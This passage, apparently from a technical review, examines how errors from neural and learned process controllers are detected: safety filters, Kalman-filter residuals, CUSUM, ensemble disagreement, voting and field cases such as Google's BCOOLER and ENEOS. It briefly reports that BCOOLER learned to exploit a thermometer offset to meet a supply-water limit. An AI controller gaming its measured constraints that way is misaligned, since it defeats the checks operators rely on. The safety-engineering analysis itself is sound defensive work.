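The loss includes both violations and operating away from the optimum. The filter without a margin cut the loss by 26%, but unpredictable disturbances kept pushing the product over the limit. Adding the margin prevented this but gave up more than half of the reduction in loss, even though it moved the limit on glucose consumption by only about 6%.

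Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the margin during operation. Their program tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller margin, compares the average losses, and moves toward the better one. It restarts the search if the losses later change noticeably. In the full case study, where random changes to the commands stood in for a learning controller, the method reduced the average loss from violations by more than 60%. The program needs no advance knowledge of the errors, which is often unavailable. But it learns by letting violations happen, so it is much better suited to a quality limit, where a violation ruins a batch of product, than to preventing a runaway. Their filter also has no terminal set and permits violations at a penalty, so it lacks the guarantee of recursive feasibility.

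TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes a newer method by Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia, the co-author of the polymer reactor study. The March 2026 paper combines shielding with a margin that adapts to the uncertainty in the system. The backup controller is a fast approximation of a robust predictive controller, which is designed to keep the plant within its limits despite model errors. The university says the method maintains the safety guarantees while reducing unnecessary interventions by the backup, but its announcement gives no violation rates.

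Margins can also depend on where the model has enough data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train several models on the same data and treat predictions as unreliable where the models disagree strongly. Their filter avoids these regions as well as known failures, and it becomes less restrictive as training data accumulates. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. Such a filter might have blocked a grade change through the range with few records until engineers had tested it. But models trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer, and Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the real system only where the model is accurate.

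No finite margin covers every possible disturbance if disturbances have no upper bound. The 2018 Safeness Index study therefore calculates probabilities, and finds that larger margins raise the chance of staying safe but reduce profit. The chance of staying safe for the whole remaining run falls as the run gets longer. For example, a controller with a 99.99% chance of staying within its limits each hour, independently of the other hours, has only about a 42% chance of doing so for a full year. The plant therefore needs a separate shutdown system, however good the filter is.

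Larger margins don't help with a hazard that is missing from the filter's limits. In the reactor, for example, the natural backup is full cooling, which can let unreacted material build up. A filter with only a temperature limit would count this as a successful recovery. Engineers could add a limit on unreacted material, but the filter would then need a model of how fast the material reacts and an estimate of how much is present. Both would add errors that the margin would also have to cover.

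## Comparing redundant estimators and separate networks

A tank can overflow even if its safety filter calculates correctly, because the filter may start from a wrong level reading. For their most important quantities, plants install two or three instruments and compare the readings. Where another instrument is too expensive or impractical, engineers can calculate a second value from other measurements, a method called analytical redundancy. They can also train several networks for the same job and compare the outputs. Neither kind of comparison reveals an error that all the compared values share.

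### A second value without a second instrument

Suppose a flow meter reads 17 m³/h. The same pipe contains a valve, and at its present opening the flow through it is

$$F = 10\sqrt{\Delta p},$$

where $\Delta p$ is the pressure drop in bar. Gauges on either side show a drop of 4 bar, so the flow should be 20 m³/h, and the residual is −3 m³/h. If the two values normally agree to within 1 m³/h, something is wrong, but it could be the meter, a gauge or a partly blocked valve. A third estimate helps. If the tank downstream is filling at 20 m³/h, the meter is the likely culprit. (The balance residuals described earlier are comparisons of this kind.)

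Many quantities have no such simple formula. Uhrig, in *Fault monitoring using neural networks*, describes training a network on records from when the equipment was known to be working. The network predicts one sensor's signal from the others, and a growing gap between the prediction and the reading means the sensor or the equipment has changed.

The alarm threshold has to allow for the model's own errors. Patan (2005) did this for a catalytic cracking process, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. One neural model represented the process, and a second represented the first one's errors, including those caused by sensor noise and by behaviour the first had missed.

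### Predict, compare, correct

An observer is a model that runs alongside the plant and uses measurements to keep its estimates close to the plant's true state. The best-known type, the Kalman filter, weights the model and the measurement by how uncertain each is.

Take a tank for which the filter's last estimate was 30.0 m³, with a standard error of 0.24 m³. The filter first predicts. Over the next ten minutes, the meters show 16 m³/h flowing in and 10 m³/h flowing out, so the tank should gain 1.0 m³ and hold 31.0 m³. Errors in the flow readings add 0.32 m³ of uncertainty, which brings the standard error to

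$$\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.32^2} = 0.40\ \text{m}^3.$$

Next it compares its estimate with the level transmitter, which indicates 30.5 m³ with a standard error of 0.30 m³. The residual is −0.5 m³. Its standard deviation should be $\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.50$ m³, so a residual of this size is ordinary.

Finally it corrects. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by the fraction

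$$K = \frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.64.$$

The new estimate is $31.0 - 0.64 \times 0.5 = 30.68$ m³. Its standard error is again 0.24 m³, smaller than the standard error of either the prediction or the measurement. *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (2024) found the same benefit from a weighted average of a model's output and a physical system's measurements. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) plots the cycle for a simulated nuclear plant. The uncertainty shrinks at each measurement, grows until the next, and stays larger for quantities that no sensor measures.

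The simplest test raises an alarm when the residual exceeds three standard deviations, which is 1.5 m³ here. If the level transmitter sticks while the tank is filling at 6 m³/h, the residual averages −1.0 m³ at the first step and settles near −1.56 m³. The alarm will probably sound within 40 minutes.

A slow drift is much harder to catch, because the filter corrects itself with the faulty reading. Suppose the transmitter reads 0.05 m³ lower at every step. Once the estimate is falling behind at the same rate, each correction equals the drift, so

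$$0.64\,r = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.08\ \text{m}^3,$$

where $r$ is the size of the residual. That is only 0.16 standard deviations. After a day the transmitter is wrong by 7.2 m³ and the estimate is wrong by nearly as much. A second estimator that ignores the transmitter and adds up the flows would expose the drift, but its own errors also grow over those hours.

A controller that uses the filter's estimate will also act on this error. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a continuously updated model of Purdue University's research reactor and controllers that receive estimated reactor states directly. A check based on those estimates would have the same errors as the controller.

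### Accumulating small discrepancies

A three-sigma limit tests each residual alone, so it is slow to detect a long run of small deviations in the same direction. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a measurement whose average has shifted by half a standard deviation crosses the limit about once in 155 samples, compared with about once in 370 when there is no shift.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the deviations up. With each residual $z_n$ expressed in standard deviations, the program calculates

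$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_n$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ pulls the sum down while the plant is normal, and resetting it at zero prevents old good data from hiding a new fault. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift that engineers want to detect.

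For a shift of 0.5, that means $k = 0.25$. The sum then gains 0.25 per sample on average, so without noise it would reach a threshold of 8 in 32 samples. With noise, the average is about 29 samples, according to a standard approximation that Bourazas gives, because resetting at zero raises the sum slightly.

| Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | CUSUM, $k=0.25$, $h=8$ |
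|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 samples | 465 | about 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | about 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | about 11 |

The CUSUM in the last column detects the half-sigma shift about five times as fast as the three-sigma limit, with nearly the same false alarm rate. The three-sigma limit is slightly faster for a large shift of three standard deviations (2.0 samples against 2.6 for the CUSUM with $k=0.5$), so engineers often run both.

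Even at one false alarm in 370 samples, a plant with 50 residuals sampled once a minute would get a false alarm roughly every seven minutes. Raising the threshold from 8 to 17.4 reduces the rate for each residual to about one a month. By the same approximation, the average time to detect a half-sigma shift increases from 29 minutes to about 66. A limit applied to each sample separately, and set for one false alarm a month, would take about a week to detect the same shift.

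These figures assume that successive samples are independent, which readings taken a minute apart usually aren't. In an example from Bourazas, each deviation includes half of the previous one, and a one-sided CUSUM designed for a false alarm every 200 samples gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to fit a model to the normal data and sum its prediction errors. A Kalman filter's residuals are already independent if its model and noise figures are right.

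A restarted plant may also need a more sensitive check for a while. Starting the sum at half its threshold cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 samples to 6.4 and shortens the interval between false alarms only from 465 samples to 430.

But a CUSUM can't recover evidence that the filter has removed. The drifting level transmitter leaves an average residual of 0.16 standard deviations, below the allowance of 0.25. With a threshold of 8, an alarm would take about 160 ten-minute steps, or more than a day, by which time the level reading would be about 8 m³ off.

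### Monitoring many variables with principal components

Testing every pair of measurements in a large plant would take thousands of residuals. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with two numbers. Engineers collect records of normal operation and scale each variable by its standard deviation. A program then finds the directions in which the scaled variables move together most and keeps the first few.

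If the columns of a matrix $P$ hold these directions, the program reconstructs each new set of readings $x$ as $\hat x = PP^{\mathsf T}x$ and calculates

$$Q = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2, \qquad T^2 = \sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the position of the readings along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the normal variance in that direction. $Q$ is large when the variables stop moving together as they used to, while $T^2$ is large when they move together as usual but farther than normal. For the two strongly correlated variables that passed separate limit checks earlier, at +2 and −2 standard deviations, $Q$ would be 80 times its normal average.

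Researchers usually test such methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 recorded variables and about 20 standard faults. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 17 of the faults. These included a multi-scale form of PCA and a set of linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others. The regressions apply analytical redundancy to every sensor at once.

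| Fault | Separate three-sigma limits | PCA | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser cooling-water temperature | 41% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Sticking reactor cooling-water valve | 87% | 79% | 99.7% |
| Temperature of the C feed | 49% | 19% | 66% |
| Undisclosed fault 16 | 43% | 29% | 65% |

PCA scored lower than separate limits on all 17 faults, which is surprising because it is designed to detect what separate limits miss. The comparison may be unfair, though, because separate limits have many more chances to raise an alarm than PCA, which had one threshold for its whole reconstruction error. If 53 variables varied independently, at least one would cross a three-sigma limit in about 13% of normal samples.

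The scores are also hard to interpret because they are accuracies, which give credit for raising no alarm during normal operation as well as for detecting faults. In the usual test series, the fault starts after 8 of the 48 hours, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 17%. PCA did no better than that on the condenser fault, and its 9% on another fault implies many false alarms. The table is better evidence that the choice of method matters than of how often any method would work. The regressions did best overall but scored below 80% on five faults, although the abstract gives their range as 80% to 100%. The table also leaves out three faults that researchers widely regard as almost undetectable.

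*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) found a more basic weakness in PCA. It monitored ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator together and disturbed only one at a time. PCA with 22 components missed every fault, while methods that allow for curved relationships between variables did detect faults. PCA approximates normal operation with a flat surface, but control loops probably make the true surface curved.

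Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* that when a plant runs in several modes, a single model of normal operation has to cover all of them. Moderate faults then fall inside the normal region, and the model detects slow faults, such as sensor drift, late. They propose a separate region for each operating condition but have so far tested their method only under fixed conditions. They also compared the relationships their network had learned with 22 pairs of sensors known to be connected, and the network did not recover all the necessary pairs. A learned relationship can therefore be useful for prediction without reflecting a physical connection, and it may fail when the plant is run differently.

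The Tennessee Eastman faults don't include a wrong command from a neural controller. PCA could include the command as a variable and flag a command that doesn't fit the other readings. But like an operating envelope, it would miss the 344 K command if none of those readings reflected the heat release.

### Parallel networks

Engineers have compared neural models with one another since at least the 1990s. The European Patent Office's *Method for detecting a faulty prediction in a neural process control* (2000), patent EP 0762245, dates from a 1995 German application and describes five neural models of a process that receive signals from the same four sensors. A common stage combines their outputs and passes the result to a controller. The common stage also calculates how widely the five outputs scatter around their average, and an alarm goes off if the scatter exceeds a limit.

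Suppose the five models estimate a reactor's heat release, and the true value is 200 kW. In familiar conditions they might give 198, 202, 200, 199 and 201 kW, with a standard deviation of 1.6 kW. After a feed change that was not in any of their training data, they might give 160, 190, 215, 240 and 180 kW. Their average of 197 kW is still nearly right, but the standard deviation of 31 kW is a good warning that the average may not stay accurate.

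If a shared sensor drifts, however, they might give 150, 152, 149, 151 and 148 kW. The standard deviation is still 1.6 kW, so no alarm sounds, even though all five estimates are about 50 kW too low. A controller using their average could set the jacket temperature to 344 K and start the runaway.

Modern ensembles, groups of networks trained for the same task, use disagreement in much the same way. Eisele and colleagues' safety filter avoids states where its models disagree. *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection* (2022) applies a similar test to wireless systems. It uses a range of models that are plausible given the training data and treats strong disagreement about new observations as a sign that conditions have changed.

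A simple formula shows how much disagreement can miss. Suppose each network's error is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part of its own. If the total error has variance $\sigma^2$ and a share $\rho$ of it is common, then for $N$ networks

$$\text{spread} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error of the average} = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)\sigma^2,$$

both expressed as variances. With five networks and $\rho = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the spread is $0.32\sigma$, but the average is typically wrong by $0.96\sigma$. An engineer who used the spread as a measure of the error would underestimate it by a factor of three. Adding networks hardly helps, because the common part doesn't average out.

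### How shared errors limit a majority vote

The same problem affects voting. Suppose three networks each give a wrong command with probability $p = 0.01$, and the plant follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

That is about 34 times better than one network. Now suppose that a tenth of each network's errors come from a common cause, such as a drifting sensor, that makes all three wrong together. The common errors have probability 0.001, and each network's separate errors have probability 0.009. The majority is then wrong with probability

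$$0.001 + 0.999\left(3 \times 0.009^2 - 2 \times 0.009^3\right) \approx 0.0012.$$

The error probability of 0.0012 is only about eight times lower than for one network, and more than four-fifths of the remaining errors are shared. Using five networks reduces the probability to 0.0010, and adding more cannot take it below that. Halving the shared fraction would reduce it much more.

An alarm that sounds when the three networks disagree would catch nearly all the separate errors but none of the shared ones. It would sound often, since at least one network makes a separate error in about 2.7% of commands. At one command per minute, that is nearly 40 commands a day, although the errors would probably cluster and produce fewer, longer alarms.

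The calculation treats every output as either right or wrong. For a valve position, two networks can err in opposite directions while the middle value stays close to correct, so taking the median may do better than the formula predicts. The median doesn't help with shared errors, which usually shift every network's output in the same direction.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known measurement of shared errors comes from ordinary software, in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson tested an approach in which several teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test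 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and as many as eight failed together once or twice. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures, a tenth of the observed number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high statistical confidence.

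In their data, version 7, from the University of Virginia, failed 71 times. Versions 12 and 14, both from the University of California at Irvine, failed in all 71 of those cases. A majority vote among the three would have been no better than version 7 alone, and possibly worse.

The students hadn't copied from one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

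A grade change with few records could be a hard part of this kind for neural controllers. The comparison is loose, because networks learn from data while the students worked from a written specification. Networks trained on the same records also probably have more in common than the 27 students did. Nobody seems to have published a similar count of shared errors for process-control networks, so the one-tenth in the voting example is only an assumption.

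Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Their original conclusions were fairly modest. They had studied one small application, and wrote that separate versions could still improve reliability, but by less than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

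Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that shared errors occur in fewer than one command in a million, engineers would have to run about three million tests without a shared error, under conditions similar to those in which the plant will run.

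Cost used to be another obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions again. Extra networks are also cheap because engineers can retrain the same design from different random starting weights, but low cost doesn't make the errors any more independent.

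### Predicted and observed states in nuclear research

In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) built NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to reactor operators and compares its networks' predictions with what then happens. They tested it on a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which uses two pumps to circulate liquid sodium through its core.

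When one pump slows down, one network uses sodium temperatures to estimate the peak temperature inside the fuel, which no sensor measures. A second network predicts how that temperature would respond if the other pump sped up. NAMAC recommends the option with the largest safety margin. After the operator acts, a program called the discrepancy checker compares the predicted temperature with the estimated one and calls for a shutdown if they differ too much.

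The networks learned from simulations in which one pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. In that scenario, the recommended action held the fuel to a maximum of 655.5 °C, close to the predicted 664.1 °C. Without it, the fuel would have reached 698.8 °C, above the 685 °C limit. When the pump slowed faster than in training, NAMAC often predicted that an unsafe outcome would be safe. Lin and colleagues state that the checker detects such cases, but they left it out of the tests that produced these error rates.

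They tested a later version of the checker in Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*. It calculates

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{x(0)}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat x_j - x_j\right)^2},$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the predicted value at step $j$, $x_j$ is the observed or estimated value, and $x(0)$ is the initial value. The program does this for core power and for fuel temperature, and sends a shutdown command if either result exceeds 10%. In one demonstration, all the discrepancies were below 1%.

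Three of the 46 simulated pump failures exceeded the limit, all involving a complete loss of pump torque at the fastest rate tested. This shows that the check responded where the networks were least accurate. Its detection rate can't be calculated, because the study doesn't report how many of the 46 recommendations were unsafe.

Lin and colleagues chose the 10% limit only for demonstration, and it is far too loose for fuel temperature. The fuel normally runs at about 600 °C, so the check allows an average discrepancy of 60 °C. If NAMAC predicted a steady 630 °C and the fuel settled at 688 °C, the discrepancy would be 9.7%, and the prediction would pass the check even though the fuel was above its safety limit. The allowed discrepancy also depends on the temperature scale, since 10% of the same normal temperature in kelvin is 87 degrees.

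A fixed limit on the discrepancy would suit the hypothetical reactor much better. If the model predicted that the reactor would stay at 350 K after the move to 344 K, the discrepancy would exceed a 2 K limit within 18 minutes, and the reactor could still be recovered at the permitted cooling rate until minute 55. An ordinary alarm at 352 K would be just as fast, but it would also sound whenever the plant deliberately ran hotter, whereas the discrepancy limit moves with the prediction.

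NAMAC's comparison of fuel temperatures can miss errors that its two networks share. One network estimates the "observed" value and another predicts the temperature, but both learned from the same simulator. If the simulator underestimates how hot the fuel gets, both values can be too low and still match. Lin and colleagues could not detect this problem in their tests, because they also used that simulator as the plant. The comparison of core power is more independent because it uses a measurement.

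*GURU* (2026), a research plan for a small transportable reactor, uses learned models to rank options quickly and validated physics models to confirm them and determine the final choice. It therefore doesn't rely on one learned model to check another, but it is not yet a demonstrated control system.

### Which differences matter most

Engineers can rarely make two estimators differ in every way, so they usually prioritize separate sensors. As with the balance checks, the separation has to be physical, because a drifting transmitter gives bad data to every network that uses it, however differently the networks work. That data can resemble normal operation in all of them.

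Redundant networks also need separate training data. In the pH example, any number of networks trained on the old controller's records would learn the same wrong sign. Engineers need either data in which something other than the old controller moved the valve, such as data from a planned plant test, or a first-principles model that doesn't depend on the records.

Using a different type of model also helps, though probably less. On the condenser fault in the Tennessee Eastman tests, methods trained on the same kind of fault-free data scored from 16% to 99.7%, so the model type affects which errors get through. But it can't add information missing from the records. Using separate teams ranks last, given how often Knight and Leveson's programs failed together. Retraining one design from new random weights gives even less independence, although disagreement between the retrained networks is still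 an easily obtained warning of unfamiliar conditions.

This order is a judgement and depends on the fault. If all the sensors are accurate and the network has learned an inverted slope, a second set of sensors will confirm the plant's state but won't correct the command. Different training data matter most in that case. A first-principles model with its own instruments covers both sensor faults and network faults better than several more networks, as long as someone keeps its heat-transfer coefficients up to date.

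## What happens when a check disagrees, and what plants and standards require

When a check rejects a command, the valve or jacket still needs a setting. The control system can hold the last command, substitute a corrected one, hand over to a conventional controller, ask the operator, or trip the plant. Each response can be dangerous, depending on what caused the disagreement and how much time remains.

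### Holding, correcting and tripping

Holding the last command works for brief faults, such as a sensor signal that drops out for a few seconds, but it is dangerous when that command started the problem. In the hypothetical runaway reactor, a check that detects the error after 20 minutes and holds the last value will keep the jacket at the erroneous 344 K.

Returning the jacket to 342 K, its setting before the error, works only within about the first half hour. After that, the reactor is so hot that it keeps heating at that setting, but full cooling at the permitted rate still works if it starts by minute 55. A stored "last good value" may therefore no longer suit the plant's state.

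A corrected command, such as one from a safety filter, depends on the readings and model used to compute it. Suppose a thermometer reads 10 K too high, and the correction cools the reactor to 340 K while feed keeps arriving at the rate meant for 350 K. The reaction then runs at about 37% of its normal speed. After an hour, enough unreacted material has built up to warm the contents by roughly 23 K if it all reacted at once. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the reaction speeds up as material accumulates. Cutting the feed along with the jacket temperature would prevent most of this buildup.

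A trip is the strongest response, but it can leave unreacted material in the vessel and cut off the flow that other units depend on. It also forces a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. If a check causes many false trips, staff will be tempted to bypass it.

For this reactor, the control system could return the jacket to 342 K during the first half hour and display the reason to the operator. After that, it should cool as fast as permitted and cut the feed. If the temperature still approaches 358.9 K, where cooling at the permitted rate stops working, a trip is the only remaining option.

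### Handing over without a bump

A conventional controller on standby can cause a sudden jump when it takes over. A PI controller calculates its command as

$$u = Ke + I,$$

where $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, $K$ is a tuning constant, and $I$ is the integral term. While the network is in charge, the standby controller's integral term keeps accumulating an error that the controller can't correct. With $K = 1$ and an integral time of 20 minutes, a reactor that stays 4 K too hot for half an hour moves $I$ by −6 K, and the jacket command would drop sharply at the handover.

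Bumpless transfer avoids the jump. At the moment of handover, the program sets

$$I = u_{\text{now}} - Ke,$$

so the conventional controller's first command equals the network's last one. This protects equipment from shocks, but after a plausible but wrong command, it makes the new controller start from the error. If the reactor is 4 K too hot and the jacket is at 344 K, integral action lowers the command by only 0.2 K per minute at first, less than half the permitted rate. A better handover after a rejected command would move directly toward the conventional controller's own value as fast as the rate limit permits.

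Handing control back and forth too often is also risky. In *Artificial Intellegence and Functional Safety*, a set of slides for the 61508 Association, Wiggins and Hume list the speed and frequency of handovers, both between systems and from a system to a person, among the things to assess. They also ask whether the transition could itself cause a failure or overwhelm the safety system. If the network regains control automatically as soon as the plant looks normal, it may send the same wrong command again. Requiring a person to switch the network back on prevents this.

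The conventional controller must also be able to control the process. Some plants adopt a learned controller because conventional control did not work well enough, so their real fallback is manual operation.

### What an operator needs to judge a normal-looking command

If a screen shows only a jacket command of 344 K and limits of 330 and 350 K, the operator has no reason to reject the command. A useful screen would also show the predicted temperature if the command continues, the measurements behind the disagreement, the time left to recover, and the effect of the proposed alternative. The operator also needs at least one reading that neither the network nor the check has used.

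An unusual command may be a good one, so the operator can't judge it by appearance alone. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* is a customer story about its learned controller at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It describes operators phoning a colleague during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to the company, these moves worked, and the operators now feel comfortable with the system.

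When a check disagrees with a neural controller, it can be hard to judge which is right. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, one such controller, which DeepMind and Google built to choose setpoints for buildings' cooling plants. The water in the supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). The chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. An operator who knew only the limit might have rejected that setpoint as too warm.

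Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for a miscalibrated sensor. But if the supply-pipe thermometer was the faulty one, the water was really 2 °F too warm, and the network had learned to exploit the error. A check that used the same thermometer would have passed the command in both cases.

Operators can also develop automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. A long run of good results probably strengthens this bias. An ENEOS staff member told Yokogawa that the control model's reliability was 100%. In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) recommends giving reviewers manageable workloads and access to the evidence behind each warning. The advice concerns AI that reviews safety reports, but it applies equally well to a control room.

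When wrong commands are rare, most of a check's alarms can be false. Suppose a network sends one command a minute, about 10,000 a week, and one of those is wrong. A check that catches 90% of wrong commands and rejects 0.1% of good ones will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and allied countries.

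CISA also warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. After several years of automatic operation, they may find it hard to resume that work suddenly during a disturbance that the learned controller could not handle.

### Google DeepMind's cooling controllers

The best-documented neural process controllers in real use run cooling plants, where mistakes are usually less dangerous than in a chemical reactor. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that Google used in its data centres. It reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chooses the settings that it predicts will use the least energy while meeting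 its safety constraints.

The chosen settings then go through what Google calls two-layer verification. The AI system checks them against constraints written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checks them against its own list. The second check could catch a corrupted message or a faulty cloud program. Gamble and Gao don't say whether it predicts the effects of the settings, so it may test only ranges and simple rules. The temperature prediction does test effects, but it comes from the same networks that guide the choice of settings.

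The system also discards settings in which it has low confidence. If it violates a constraint, it fails over smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety. The company reported savings of about 30% and safe operation, but did not report the number of rejected commands or failovers.

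The 2022 paper on BCOOLER describes a controller that chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves, such as a range of 40 to 52 °F for each chiller, and the program could guarantee that it met them. Another 24 constraints applied to measurements that the settings would affect, such as the temperature of the supply water.

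At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 candidate commands that met the first set of constraints. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value of each constrained measurement over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, the program kept a candidate only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With a limit of 45 °F and an average prediction of 44.6 °F, a candidate passed if $\sigma$ was 0.3 °F but not if it was 0.6 °F. This makes the check more cautious where the networks disagree, but it doesn't help with errors that all ten share.

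Early versions had such an error. The old rule-based controller had rarely changed many of its settings, so networks trained on its records could predict well without using the commands at all. A check based on such a network is useless because it predicts the same outcome for every command. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what experts and historical data suggested. They built a few dozen of these tests and made the combined score the main criterion for deploying a new model, even when the ordinary prediction error got worse.

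To fix the networks, the researchers chose the inputs for each prediction by hand. They also discarded the old controller's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which left about a tenth as much data. The networks' original failure is rare evidence from working plants that a consequence check can fail for the same reason as the controller it checks.

The 15-minute horizon was also too short for some decisions. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision to switch one off depended on whether the remaining chillers would provide enough cooling for that long. The researchers replaced the networks with hand-written rules for this decision.

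If no candidate passed, or if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, control returned to the old rule-based system until a person switched BCOOLER back on. The second trigger acts only after a violation, which may be acceptable in a building but could be too late in a reactor. The building's own control system also ran safety checks on each command and could modify it.

BCOOLER's developers report that in three-month trials it used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at a university and 13% less at a commercial building. It met the 24 measurement constraints about as often as the rule-based controller did, and both sometimes broke them, partly because some limits were too tight. The researchers could not test each safeguard separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the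 evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

### Yokogawa's controller at ENEOS Materials

The ENEOS controller, which is not a neural network, runs a more hazardous process. The process purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, and the controller has to keep the liquid level in a distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Almost everything known about the controller comes from the two companies.

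Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article produced with Yokogawa's support, gives an ENEOS manager's account of the safeguards. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data, reviewed its actions, and trained it further if they could not explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller began moving the valves directly only after that period.

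These steps tested the consequences of the controller's commands before it began running the plant. During automatic operation, rule-based limits constrain its commands, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active. Operators can also stop the controller and return to conventional operation. None of the published accounts describes an automatic prediction of each command's effect, so the rule-based limits may check only whether each command is within a set range.

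The manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". That is a sound principle, and the long trial with operators was a sensible precaution. But the companies haven't published how many recommendations the operators rejected or whether any of the rejected ones would have been dangerous.

Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and ran stably through a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. By 2026, according to ENEOS, it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. This record is encouraging, but it is too short to show much about rare events. If dangerous errors occurred at random once every ten years on average, there would still be about a 67% chance of none in four years.

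The accounts also differ on how much the model changed. According to the 2023 press release, the same model could remain in use after plant modifications, while the later customer story describes a new version that started after the 2022 shutdown. They may refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters because each new version needs its own assessment. The team also hopes to use the technology in its polymerisation plant, though it expects this to be difficult. Polymerisation releases heat, so range checks would probably protect less there than they do on the distillation column's level.

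### What standards and official guidance require

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. IEC (2016) says the standard is meant to ensure that people can trust such a system to bring the process to a safe state or keep it there. The collection IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment.

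The standard lets a plant exclude its ordinary control system from these requirements if that system is separate enough that its failure can't compromise the safety system. It also lets the plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection layer in the ordinary control system. A neural controller would normally be part of that system. The standard has no separate category for errors within limits, but a properly separated trip acts on the plant's state, whatever the cause, so it can respond to the effects of a plausible but wrong command without detecting that the command is wrong.

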